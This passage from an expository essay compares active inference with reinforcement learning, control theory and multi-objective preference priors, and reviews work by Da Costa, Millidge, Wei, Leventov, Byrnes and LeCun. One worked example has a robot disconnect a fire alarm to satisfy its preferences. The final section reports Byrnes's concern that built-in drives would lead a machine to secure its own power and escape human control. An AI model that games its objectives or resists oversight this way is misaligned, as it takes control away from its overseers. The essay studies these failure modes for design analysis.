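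In a finite problem, a finite β is enough. The entropy of T future states with n possible values each is at most T log n, so if the best sequence beats the next best by Δ in expected reward, any β above (T log n)/Δ will work. With 100 states, ten steps and a margin of 1, that threshold is about 46. The infinite limit would make a bad prior, because it gives zero probability to everything except the best states.

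A preference prior steep enough to guarantee reward maximisation also stops the agent from giving up any reward for information it won't use. Active inference therefore recovers expected utility maximisation where its own objective has the least effect on what the agent does.

### KL control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

KL control is an engineering method that charges an agent for pushing a system away from how it would behave if left alone. If p₀ gives the probability of each path without control and q its probability with control, the agent minimises

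D[q‖p₀] − E[R]

If a designer sets p̃ ∝ p₀ exp(R), the KL control objective D[q‖p₀] − E_q[R] equals, up to a constant, the single divergence D[q‖p̃], which is the risk term of EFE. Da Costa and colleagues obtain KL control by removing the ambiguity term from EFE. Fully observed tasks have no ambiguity, and Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, conclude that active inference on such tasks is equivalent to KL control.

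But the equivalence depends on the prior. Under a prior proportional to exp(R) alone, all paths count as equally natural, so the agent incurs no extra penalty for holding a pendulum upright instead of letting it hang.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning looks similar, but its agents maximise reward plus the entropy of their own actions, which keeps their behaviour varied while they learn. Da Costa and colleagues describe it as combining reward with entropy over *states*, which can differ from entropy over actions.

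Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The first always leads to room A, and the second leads to A or B with equal probability. The rooms are equally rewarding, and the agent can always tell which one it is in. A maximum-entropy learner values the buttons equally and presses each half the time. An EFE agent scores the second button 0.69 nats better because that button makes the future state less predictable. With the usual softmax, the agent presses the second button two-thirds of the time.

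To remove the difference, the designer has to put the environment's randomness into the preference prior, so that p̃ is proportional to the probability of the states given the actions, multiplied by exp(R). The environment's randomness then appears in both the prediction and the preference and cancels, leaving only the entropy of the actions. Dropping the ambiguity term therefore recovers the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning objective only with this unusual prior.

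### Control as inference

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can also be derived through control as inference, the machine learning method most similar to active inference. The designer starts with an ordinary model of states and actions and adds an imaginary observation at each step, the "optimality variable", which is 1 if the step went well. This variable is 1 with probability exp(r), where r is the reward, shifted so that it is never positive. The agent assumes that the variable is 1 at every step and infers its actions from that assumption.

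Millidge and colleagues argue that control as inference differs from active inference mainly in where value enters the model. Control as inference encodes value in a likelihood, the probability of success given a state and action, so preferences don't bias the rest of the model's description of the world. Active inference instead uses a prior that favours rewarding observations.

The choice affects behaviour. If the agent compares fixed plans and cannot see the state directly, each framework minimises the following:

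Control as inference: −E[r] + ambiguity

Active inference: −E[log p̃(o)] + ambiguity − H[o]

H[o] is the entropy of the predicted observations, so the last two terms add up to minus the information gain. In the T-maze, a one-step planner using control as inference is therefore indifferent between the cue and the middle, while the active inference agent prefers the cue. Control as inference explores only through random actions, which Millidge and colleagues contrast with the directed exploration of active inference.

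Da Costa and colleagues say that active inference minimises ambiguity and control as inference doesn't, while Millidge and colleagues say that control as inference has an ambiguity term and active inference lacks one. Da Costa and colleagues mean the usual, fully observed version of control as inference, whereas Millidge and colleagues extend it to hidden states. Millidge and colleagues also write the active inference objective in its observation form, where ambiguity is still present but is included in the information gain term.

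### Why assuming success makes plans too optimistic

An agent that conditions on success can overestimate its chance of a good outcome. Suppose a safe road has a reward of −1, and a shortcut crosses an old bridge that is equally likely to hold, for a reward of 0, or collapse, for a reward of −10. The shortcut's expected reward is −5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe road.

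Now let the agent assume success. The probability of success is exp(−1) = 0.37 on the safe road and almost 0.5 on the shortcut. An agent that started out indifferent between the two routes infers that it took the shortcut with probability 58%, and that if it did, the bridge held with probability 99.995%. Making the collapse a hundred times worse would barely change these probabilities, because exp(−10) is already close to zero.

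The mistake is letting the assumption of success change the agent's beliefs about things it doesn't control. Following the machine learning researcher Sergey Levine, Millidge and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to hold the agent's beliefs about the environment's dynamics fixed and infer only the actions. The two roads then score −1 and −5, and the agent takes the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

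An ordinary EFE planner avoids the problem because it predicts the results of each policy before applying its preferences. Planning by minimising variational free energy with the goal built into the model has the problem, so Nuijten and colleagues needed their planning correction.

### When active inference finds the Bellman optimum

A planner with the right objective may still search badly, so Da Costa and colleagues ask when active inference agents choose Bellman optimal actions. A rule for choosing actions based on states is Bellman optimal if no other rule collects more expected reward from any state at any time.

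The optimality theorems assume finitely many states, actions and time steps. They also assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward function, that its preference prior is proportional to exp(βR), and that β goes to infinity. If the state is hidden, the agent's inference about it must also be exact. Under these conditions, the standard active inference scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is guaranteed to be optimal only for a planning horizon of one step. Sophisticated inference, which plans later actions for each situation the agent might then face, is optimal for any finite horizon.

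The standard scheme chooses badly when the best second move depends on where a random first move leads. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and every fixed sequence of moves succeeds half the time. The standard agent prefers a guaranteed reward of 0.6, although an agent that chose its second move after seeing the result of the first would get 1. Replanning after the first move doesn't help, because the standard agent has already given up the better option by then.

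The theorem guarantees optimality only for a one-step horizon, but the standard scheme also finds the optimum over longer horizons if the agent sees the state and its actions have deterministic results. In that case, a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a policy that adapts to new observations.

Sophisticated inference succeeds because, in the limit, it is the same algorithm as backward induction, which Da Costa and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. Backward induction finds the best last action for every situation, then the best second-to-last action given those, and so on back to the present. The recursive form of EFE performs the same steps. This comes close to architectural equivalence, but with a planning algorithm that already has a full model of its task. Implementations of sophisticated inference generally approximate the inference about hidden states,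 so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

The theorems also have little bearing on reinforcement learning in the strict sense, which is learning to act when the transitions or rewards are unknown. Da Costa and colleagues call the problem they solve stochastic control, and they say that all active inference agents are model-based, whereas many reinforcement learners have no model. They see some similarity between Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and a simple scheme that counts how often each state produces each observation. The resemblance is thin, because Q-learning updates the value of an action using the estimated value of the next state, which is how a distant reward comes to affect the values of earlier actions, and the counting scheme has no such step.

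### Curiosity as a substitute for foresight

Wei instead takes the best possible reward maximiser as the standard and asks how much less reward an EFE agent earns.

Wei compares three agents, all of which update their beliefs as observations come in. The Bayes-optimal agent also takes those future updates into account when it plans. The naive agent plans as if it will never observe anything again, so it assigns no value to looking at a cue. The EFE agent plans the same way but receives a bonus for information. Wei shows that this bonus partly makes up for leaving future updates out of planning, and in this sense EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

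The support for this is a pair of upper bounds on lost reward. The bounds share one term, and the other is proportional to the following, where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward:

Naive agent: γR/(1 − γ)²

EFE agent: γR/(1 − γ)² − 1/(1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bonus lowers this term from 90 to 80. With γ = 0.99, the term falls from 9,900 to 9,800, a drop of only 1%. So the guaranteed improvement shrinks relative to the possible loss as the agent looks further ahead. It also shrinks as rewards get larger, even though Wei recommends large differences in reward to designers.

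A smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller, and the theorem's assumptions are demanding. One requires every observation the agents receive to have an expected information gain of at least 2 nats. An observation with n possible values can provide at most log n nats, so each one needs at least eight possible values. The cue in the T-maze provides 0.69 nats, which is too little. Wei calls the assumption conservative and partly a numerical convenience. The theorem plausibly explains why the bonus can help, but it doesn't cover the small tasks in which researchers usually demonstrate active inference.

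The account also implies that sophisticated inference doesn't need the curiosity bonus, because that planner already anticipates its future observations. Wei points out that it would match the Bayes-optimal agent without the bonus, and that the bonus breaks this match unless the preferences are steep enough to outweigh it. So if only reward matters, the case for built-in curiosity is strongest for agents that plan poorly.

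### PID control

The reduction to classical control theory uses variational free energy and involves no planning. A PID controller, the standard device for keeping a quantity at a set value, adds up three responses to the error: one proportional to its present size, one to its accumulated total (the integral) and one to its rate of change (the derivative). The strength of each response is set by a number called a gain. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) connects this device to active inference.

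The agent's model covers a reading y, its rate of change y′ and the rate of change of that, y″. According to *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review that covers the result, the model is linear in the simplest way, with each observation equal to the corresponding hidden state plus noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the surprise of a reading is half its squared distance from the predicted value μ, times the precision, plus a constant. The agent adjusts its action a in whatever direction lowers free energy. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) gives the resulting rule, on the assumption that a unit of action raises all three observations by one unit:

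da/dt = −π₀(y − μ) − π₁(y′ − μ′) − π₂(y″ − μ″)

If the agent firmly believes that the reading is at its target and not changing, integrating the rule over time gives a PID controller, with the precisions π₀, π₁ and π₂ as its integral, proportional and derivative gains.

If a room stays at 17°C with a target of 20°C and π₀ = 0.1, heater output rises by 0.3 units per unit of time until the room warms up. If someone opens a window, the same term raises the output to compensate. In the simulation in *Nonmodular architectures*, the controller moves a block to a target position despite an unexpected external force, even though the agent's estimates of the block's position and velocity are very inaccurate. The agent's "belief" doubles as a set point, which causes trouble for agents that also have to plan.

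If the two controllers have the same gains and the belief is fixed at the target, they are fully equivalent in behaviour, producing the same output in every situation. This equivalence no longer holds if the belief can move. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a robot controller that matches a PI controller (one without the derivative term) only as a rate parameter goes to infinity.

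The probabilities also add little to the derivation, because anyone who adjusts an action to reduce a weighted sum of these squared errors gets the same controller. Active inference adds a reading of the gains as precisions. *Predictive Coding* presents this reading as useful because it exposes the assumptions behind PID control and suggests how an engineer could add knowledge of the system.

More advanced control methods match active inference less closely. Linear quadratic Gaussian control estimates the state from noisy readings, then applies a feedback gain calculated from a model of the system and a cost for errors and effort. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* notes that this method and active inference both use Bayesian inference but differ in how they formulate states and costs and how they minimise the costs. *Nonmodular architectures* replaces the calculated feedback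 gain with the learning rates of the free energy minimisation.

### Unifications that run the other way

Several researchers present active inference as the special case. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) introduces it as a form of control as inference, and *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) derives an equivalent of it from optimal control with hidden states. In his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge describes each framework as a variant of the other. He says that control as inference is roughly active inference with the free energy of the future as its objective, and that active inference is control as inference with a nonstandard objective, expected free energy (EFE).

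Active inference can also be treated as a special case of reinforcement learning, if rewards may depend on the agent's beliefs. Wei rewrites EFE as a reward of this kind and derives a Bellman-style recursion for it. An ordinary POMDP can't represent such a reward, because its expected reward is a weighted average over states and information gain is not. But researchers had extended POMDPs to belief-dependent rewards by 2010, five years before EFE appeared.

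*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) presents the broadest of the rival schemes. It describes a decision problem by how trajectories arise, how much each one is worth, and how the agent combines those values under uncertainty. A Bellman equation holds when the dynamics and the returns both break down into steps and the method of combining values is consistent with both breakdowns. Much of the difference between the frameworks in this section is then in how an agent combines values over its actions and over the environment's responses. A "soft maximum" here is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which gives more weight to better values.

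| Over the agent's actions | Over the next states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Average | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Soft maximum | Average | Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning; control as inference with fixed dynamics |
| Maximum | Soft maximum | Risk-seeking control |
| Maximum | Worst case | Robust control |
| Soft maximum | Soft maximum | Conditioning on success without the remedy |

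The bottom row follows from their formula and describes the agent that took the shortcut over the bridge. That agent was optimistic because it treated the bridge's behaviour the same way as its own choices. Rosas and colleagues describe active inference as closely related to the second row.

They trace its use of priors in place of rewards to one of their three "dualities", which are ways of changing one part of an agent's description to compensate for a change in another, so that its choices stay the same. An expected value multiplies probabilities by utilities, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. In the heating example, if running the heater doesn't reduce utility, the expected utilities are 9 for heating and 5 for waiting. One of their transformations lowers the utility of warmth from 10 to 5 and raises its probability from 0.9 to 0.947 for heating and from 0.5 to 0.667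 for waiting. The expected utilities become 4.74 and 3.33, but the ranking stays the same, as it would for any other options, so nobody could tell from the agent's choices which description is right.

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues including Friston and Parr, proposes another unification. Its agent has a joint distribution over its inputs and internal variables, and it acts and learns to reduce the divergence of that distribution from a target. Different targets yield representation learning, information seeking or control. Wei notes that EFE on a fully observed task is a distribution-matching objective of this type.

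In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) treats active inference as one way for an agent to keep its options open within some constraint. Another is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe. Kiefer quotes an earlier claim that empowerment is active inference without risk, and argues that expected free energy without preferences has nearly the same effect.

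Empowerment and information gain can differ even in simple cases. A light switch in a familiar room gives an agent 0.69 nats of empowerment, since it can choose between two observations, but no information gain, since it knows what each choice will do. A weather report gives it 0.69 nats of information gain but no empowerment. An agent that seeks only information would therefore choose the report over the switch, while one that seeks only empowerment would do the opposite.

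In 2025, Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi extended this line of work to AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable model of its environment and maximises expected reward. They interpret a term in Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, as a form of empowerment, and describe Self-AIXI's planning as minimising expected free energy. This links the objectives but doesn't provide a working agent, because AIXI is uncomputable.

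Active inference can include its rivals as special cases if it is given a specially built prior, and they can include it if reward is allowed to depend on the agent's beliefs. The derivations show exactly where two agents will disagree, as with the two buttons or the light switch, but they don't establish which framework is more fundamental.

### How built agents compare

One framework could still perform better than another. Da Costa and colleagues cite studies in which active inference often, though not always, matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, with marked gains in environments that keep changing. They also say it was still unclear whether active inference could scale to the harder problems that reinforcement learning already handled. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains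 to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

The paper's own agent, DAIF, does bring gains. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole spread of rewards it might collect instead of just the average. DAIF adds a probabilistic encoding that can group similar situations. The tests covered 19 continuous control tasks: soft robots in EvoGym, simulated walking bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, and some of those bodies again with only camera images as input. The table gives each method's average rank (1 is best) by the area under its learning curve, a measure that favors fast learning.

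| Method | Soft robots (7 tasks) | Walking bodies (7 tasks) | Camera images (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIF | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| DTD3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| DSAC | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DRND | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| DrQ-v2 | not run | not run | 3.5 |

DAIF also ranked first in all three groups for final performance, with average ranks of 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0. The most informative comparison is with DTD3, which is DAIF without the active inference component. DAIF needed only about 12% more computing time than DTD3. Ranks don't show the size of a lead, though, and Akgül and colleagues say that where DAIF doesn't improve on the best existing methods, it roughly matches them.

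A smaller experiment supports their explanation of the gains. In a grid world where the agent sees two coordinates but only a single underlying coordinate matters, DAIF kept finding the goal as the distance grew, while a model-based learner and a plain distributional learner failed. Without such hidden structure, DAIF did no better than the plain distributional learner.

It is less clear that these results should be credited to *active inference*. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that DAIF has no explicit EFE objective and no separate term for information gain. They derived it from a version of the theory in which the remaining planning terms amount to maximum-entropy policy search, then got better results by replacing the entropy bonus with random noise in the actions. DAIF also learns no model of how the environment changes, so it isn't an active inference agent by Da Costa and colleagues'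 definition. The experiments show that the theory can lead to a good reinforcement learner, but not that active inference outperforms reinforcement learning.

AXIOM, which Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES presented in 2025, stays closer to the original scheme. It learns a model of the objects on a screen and plans with expected reward plus information gain. They gave it 10,000 steps on each of ten games. On most of them, it did at least as well as DreamerV3, a model-based reinforcement learner, and BBF, a model-free one. They also designed the games, which consist of a few simple moving objects, and AXIOM's model assumes a world of that kind. Its advantage may therefore come more from those assumptions than from EFE.

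In *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston ran a closer comparison, between an active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learner that also had a model. The reinforcement learner explored by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one possible world at random from its beliefs and acting as if it were true. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the two behaved similarly when the active inference agent had preferences over outcomes, and both still sought information when the reward was removed.

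## Several objectives in a single preference prior

A household robot may have to clean the floor, keep its battery charged and stay out of people's way. Engineers often give such a robot a separate score for each objective. An active inference agent has a single preference prior, so the claim that active inference covers other agent designs implies that one probability distribution can replace all those scores.

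Advocates of active inference seem never to have said explicitly that a single preference prior can hold several objectives. Da Costa and colleagues say more generally that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions can, in theory, be rewritten as active inference, and these algorithms presumably include some with several rewards. The AI safety writer Roman Leventov comes closer in *Active Inference as a Formalisation of Instrumental Convergence* (2022), which describes human preferences that cover an air temperature between 15 and 30°C, a body temperature of about 37°C, the fluidity of the blood and some psychological states. In his account, deeper goals such as survival and procreation appear only through these preferences, which evolution has shaped.

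In another post, *The Two Conceptions of Active Inference* (2022), Leventov treats active inference as an architecture that engineers can compare directly with reinforcement learning and other designs. But Leventov doesn't claim in either post that every agent with separate objectives has an equivalent agent with a single prior. That is an inference from the general claim, and testing it means trying to construct the priors.

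A softmax turns any suitable utility function into a prior, so the difficult part of putting several objectives into one prior is finding a rule that combines them into a single utility.

### Products and mixtures of priors

The simplest way to combine two goals is to write a prior for each and multiply them:

p̃(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p̃(x) = w₁ log p₁(x) + w₂ log p₂(x) + constant

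This is scalarisation by a weighted sum, the standard way to turn several objectives into one number. The weights act as precisions. Raising w₁ sharpens p₁, so the agent gives up more of the other goal to get outcomes that p₁ favours.

A designer can also average the priors, for example p̃ = ½p₁ + ½p₂. This mixture represents a different kind of preference. Suppose one prior gives a clean floor probability 0.9 and doesn't depend on the battery, while the other gives a full battery probability 0.9 and doesn't depend on the floor. The combined preferences are:

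| Outcome | Product | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor and full battery | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Clean floor only | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Full battery only | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Under the product prior, achieving each goal raises the log preference by 2.2 nats. Under the mixture prior, achieving one goal raises it by 1.6 nats, and achieving the other as well adds only 0.6. This second increase can't exceed 0.69 nats, however strongly the designer favours each goal. A robot with the product prior therefore tries to do both jobs, but one with the mixture prior gains little from doing a second job after the first.

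The two methods also differ in when they give an outcome zero probability. A product does so if any one of its factors does, so a single goal can rule out an outcome, whereas a mixture does so only if all its components do.

Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022), in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference*, built an agent whose preference prior is a product. They divide its observations into groups, write a separate preference for each group, and add up the risks. This makes the preferences much easier to specify. Each of their test images shows a simple figure that varies in shape, size, orientation and two coordinates, with 760,320 possible combinations. A single preference table would need an entry for every combination, while five separate tables need only 114 entries in total. In their task, however, the preferred position depends on the shape, so those variables have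 to share a table.

Adding the risks this way is exact only if the groups are independent in the agent's predictions. Suppose two plans each leave the floor clean half the time and the battery full half the time. Under one plan the two outcomes are independent, while under the other the jobs always succeed or fail together. Both plans have the same separate risks and the same weighted sum of utilities. But the risk computed from the joint distribution is 0.69 nats higher when the jobs are linked, because the predicted outcomes are less spread out. An agent with one joint prior can therefore choose differently from an agent that adds up its separate risks.

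A flat prior over something like a lamp's colour rewards the agent for leaving the colour to chance, so it doesn't express indifference. Champion and colleagues avoid this by setting the preferred distribution equal to the predicted one when the agent has no preference, so the colour adds no risk.

### Set-points and balance

Many objectives are matters of degree, such as keeping a temperature or a battery charge near a target. A designer can represent each target, or set-point, with a bell curve. If d₁ and d₂ are the deviations from two targets and π₁ and π₂ are the precisions of the curves, then

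−log p̃ = ½(π₁d₁² + π₂d₂²) + constant

With both precisions set to 1, the penalty is 8 nats for deviations of (0, 4) and 4 nats for deviations of (2, 2). An agent that just added up the deviations would be indifferent, since both pairs sum to 4. Squaring the deviations penalizes large errors disproportionately, so the agent balances its objectives instead of meeting one perfectly and neglecting the other.

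The precisions also make deviations in different units comparable. If the precision is 1 per squared degree for temperature and 0.01 per squared percentage point for charge, then being one degree off is as bad as being ten percentage points short of charge.

Squared costs can also lead an agent to compromises that a weighted sum never selects. Suppose three plans have costs of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two objectives. For any weights that add up to one, at least one of the extreme plans has a weighted total of 5 or less, while the compromise has a total of 6. If the preference for each objective is a bell curve centred on zero with a precision of 1, the penalty is 50 nats for each extreme plan and 36 for the compromise.

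So a single prior can do more than take an average of linear scores. But an expected utility maximiser whose utility falls with the square of each deviation would make the same choices when outcomes are certain, and control engineers have used squared penalties for decades. The balance comes from the shape of the curve, whether the designer calls it a prior or a utility.

### Priorities that depend on context

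A robot should give more weight to its battery when the charge is low, and it should put a fire alarm ahead of its cleaning schedule. A designer can write these priorities as a conditional prior, p̃(x|c), with a different preference over outcomes x for each context c. The shaped goals that Torresan and colleagues tested are a simple case in which the context is the time.

This can go wrong if the agent can change the context. Suppose a robot's preferences give probability 0.99 to being outside when the alarm is ringing and 0.99 to being inside when it is silent, with no preference about the alarm itself. When the alarm rings, the robot can try to leave, which works 80% of the time, or disconnect the alarm and stay inside. Ignoring a constant common to both options, leaving has a risk of 0.43 nats and disconnecting the alarm has a risk of 0.01 nats, so the robot disconnects the alarm. To prevent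 this, the designer could make the preference depend on whether there is a fire, or on whether the alarm was ringing before the robot acted.

Leventov thinks context poses a deeper problem. In *A Reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he rejects most criticisms of the theory but considers active inference "already doomed" as a general theory of agency because it cannot handle what he calls the intrinsic contextuality of inference and decision-making. He compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which is also wrong in general but still useful.

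Contextuality in this sense means that an agent's judgements in different contexts don't fit together into one joint distribution. For example, someone has to schedule three meetings, each in the morning or the afternoon. Whenever she considers two of them, she wants them in different halves of the day. At least two of the three must fall in the same half, so no distribution over complete schedules can match what she wants for every pair. If the pairs are treated equally, each can differ with probability at most 2/3. The designer could add a variable for which pair she is considering and write a prior for each value. That would reproduce her preferences, but they would no longer come from a single distribution over schedules.

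### Preferences that no single prior can represent

A robot might also have strict priorities, ranking outcomes by safety and considering speed only when two outcomes are exactly equally safe. Economists call such an ordering lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. If safety and speed are continuous quantities, no preference prior can represent this ordering.

The proof, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954, works by contradiction. Suppose some function u, such as log p̃, gave better outcomes higher values. At each level of safety, u must be higher for a fast outcome than for a slow one, which leaves a gap between the two values. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because every outcome at the safer level ranks above every outcome at the less safe level. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety has its own fraction.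 But a continuous scale of safety has more levels than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

If safety and speed come in a limited number of grades, a steep enough prior can rank all the outcomes correctly. With 100 grades of speed, one nat apart, making each grade of safety worth 100 nats is enough. But when outcomes are uncertain, safety no longer always takes priority over speed. A 0.5% chance of losing one grade of safety lowers the expected log preference by half a nat, so the robot would accept that chance to gain one grade of speed.

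Giving unsafe outcomes zero probability makes safety an absolute requirement, but this helps only if some policy is completely safe. The designer could instead use two priors in turn, one to select the safest policies and another to choose the fastest of those. This works, but the agent then has two priors and a rule for the order in which to apply them.

A preference prior also can't represent incomplete preferences, because it gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but it often doesn't.

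A set of priors can represent an agent's preferences if the agent prefers one outcome to another only when every prior gives the first a higher probability. Suppose one prior puts the log probability of music 2 nats above that of law, another puts law 2 nats above music, and a pay rise adds half a nat to law in both. Both priors then rank law with the rise above law without it, but they still rank law and music in opposite orders. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that incomplete preferences over gambles correspond to a set of utility functions in this way, provided the preferences meet the other usual conditions. When the priors rank the options differently, the agent needs a further rule to decide what to do.

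### Choosing a trade-off after seeing the options

A designer must set the weights and precisions before the agent starts to plan, and sometimes nobody can set them sensibly that early. For example, the amount of radiation a Mars rover should accept to save an hour may depend on which routes are available. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent can learn a range of good trade-offs and leave the choice between them until later. The plans worth keeping are the Pareto-optimal ones, for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

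Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues (2024), in *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference*, use active inference to make that later choice. Their robot repeats a task many times and has to learn what its actions cost in time, energy or risk. Each round has four steps:

1. A planner finds the plans that complete the task and are Pareto-optimal according to the current cost estimates. It lowers the estimates for actions the robot has seldom tried, which encourages exploration.
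2. A selector picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy (EFE). The preference prior is a bell curve over total costs, which the user supplies, and the information gain concerns the true costs of actions.
3. The robot carries out the plan and measures what it cost.
4. It updates its cost estimates by Bayes' rule.

In a simulated Mars mission, a rover collected mineral samples and could choose between a nearby site in the sun and a more distant one in the shade. The user preferred trips of about 90 minutes with 6 micrograys of radiation. The planner's early routes all crossed sand, so the rover then had to wash, which added a lot of time and radiation. By the 25th trip the planner had found better routes. By the 35th its estimate of the set of trade-offs was roughly correct, but it chose a less preferred one because that plan would be more informative. After 150 trips it often chose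 the trade-off the user liked best.

Strict priorities lie outside the preference prior, in a logical formula that specifies the task and any safety rules and that every plan must satisfy. Amorese and colleagues also restrict the selector to Pareto-optimal plans, because users don't know in advance what the robot can achieve and may aim too low.

Set-points make this filter necessary. Suppose one plan takes 90 minutes and another takes 60, both involve 6 micrograys of radiation, and the robot would learn the same from either. The user's bell curve has a standard deviation of about 12 minutes, so it penalises the faster plan by 3.2 nats only for missing the target. Without the filter, the selector would choose the slower plan even though it has no advantage.

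The width of the bell curve controls how freely the robot explores. If the user widens it, the preference weakens relative to information gain, and the selector tries more of the alternatives.

Amorese and colleagues compared their selector with random selection, fixed weights and TOPSIS, a method that scores plans by their closeness to an ideal. In a grid world with ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs, the EFE selector learned the trade-offs most accurately over 300 rounds, but its chosen plans fell short of Pareto-optimal by about as much as randomly selected ones. Methods that learn more about the trade-offs generally choose worse plans while learning.

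### Dividing a cake

The objectives so far belonged to one robot or one user, but Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, considers objectives that belong to different parties. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to build one agent to act for both. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under plausible assumptions, an expected utility maximiser that represents them must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

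Whichever of Alice and Bob has more weight gets all the cake. If their weights are equal, the agent is indifferent between all divisions, and the smallest incentive can make it give everything to one of them. An expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes, even though Alice and Bob might think the toss fair, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities.

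An EFE agent can prefer tossing a coin to decide who gets a cake over giving it to either person for certain. Suppose its preference prior gives probability 0.5 to Alice getting the cake and 0.5 to Bob getting it. A fair coin toss produces exactly that distribution, so its risk is zero. Giving the cake to Alice for certain has a risk of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and so does giving it to Bob. If ambiguity is the same for every option, the agent prefers the toss by 0.69 nats.

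The agent would randomise between any two outcomes it liked equally, such as serving the cake on a red plate or a blue one, so this behaviour only resembles fairness.

The agent also has no reason to honour the result. Suppose the coin favours Alice and the agent plans again before handing over the cake. Giving it to her now has a risk of 0.69 nats, while another toss has a risk of zero, so the agent tosses again. If tossing carries no penalty and the agent replans each time, it never hands over the cake. A fair-minded person would stick to the first toss, because they care that Alice and Bob both had a chance. To represent that, the designer would have to include the history of the toss in the outcomes and prefer histories in which the winner gets the cake.

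Some readers of Ngo's example replied that it is less of a problem for expected utility than it seems. If Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, she should accept a deal that gives the whole cake to whoever is easier to supply, because she can expect more cake overall. If each extra slice matters less to her and Bob than the one before, weighting their utilities equally produces an even split. For example, if utility is the square root of one's share, splitting the cake evenly gives a total utility of 1.41, while giving it all to one person gives 1.

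Ngo accepts both points but says they depend on idealised bargaining. Alice and Bob would have reasons to lie about the cost of supplying them, and whoever learned they would get no cake would have a reason to break the deal. An EFE agent's preference for coin tosses doesn't solve these problems.

### LeCun's cost module as a preference prior

Built-in drives can also be separate objectives. LeCun (2022) designed an architecture for autonomous machines in which an "intrinsic cost" module has several hard-wired terms. These might include pain, hunger (low battery charge), and the company of humans. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost from the current state. A third, the configurator, adjusts the system to the current task.

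Each of these parts has a rough counterpart in active inference:

| LeCun's module | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost | A fixed preference prior proportional to exp(−cost), with one factor for each drive |
| Critic | A learned preference over intermediate states, which favours those that lead to low cost later |
| Configurator | A context variable that changes the precision of each factor |

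If the preferences are steep enough to outweigh the entropy and information terms in EFE, the two agents pursue the same objective. This recovers the objective but not all of the architecture.

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the machine's behaviour doesn't collapse or drift. Active inference doesn't guarantee that preferences stay fixed, since it leaves their source open. According to Leventov, in a narrower form of the theory, preferences are beliefs that the agent acquires by inference, like any others. A designer can freeze the preference prior, but that is an additional decision about the architecture.

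Merging the factors also hides where a preference comes from. If a state has a log preference of −4, hunger might contribute −3 and pain −1, or the other way round. The total doesn't show which, nor does it separate what the critic has learned from what was there from the start.

In a discussion below his post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that storing a system's world model and value function separately matters in practice, even if each is a mass of unreadable numbers. His reason is that engineers then know where each one is, what it does and how it changes, and can intervene accordingly.

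Leventov replied in the same discussion that immutability is a matter of degree, since an "immutable" module can be seen as one that learns very slowly, whenever its engineers revise it. On this view, a preference prior with a very low learning rate would work much like LeCun's cost module, and the guarantee would come from the people who control the revisions.

Freezing the module may not be enough. The intrinsic cost takes its input from the machine's internal representation of the world, which keeps changing as the machine learns. Byrnes says he doesn't understand how an immutable cost would work in that case. For example, a variable that tracks laughter when engineers freeze the cost might later track any loud noise. A fixed prior over learned hidden states has the same weakness.

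### Drives that pull in different directions

Byrnes worries mainly about what the drives would make the machine do. A robot that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Pain and curiosity also give it reasons to escape human control. LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases to the drives that are supposed to make the machine kind.

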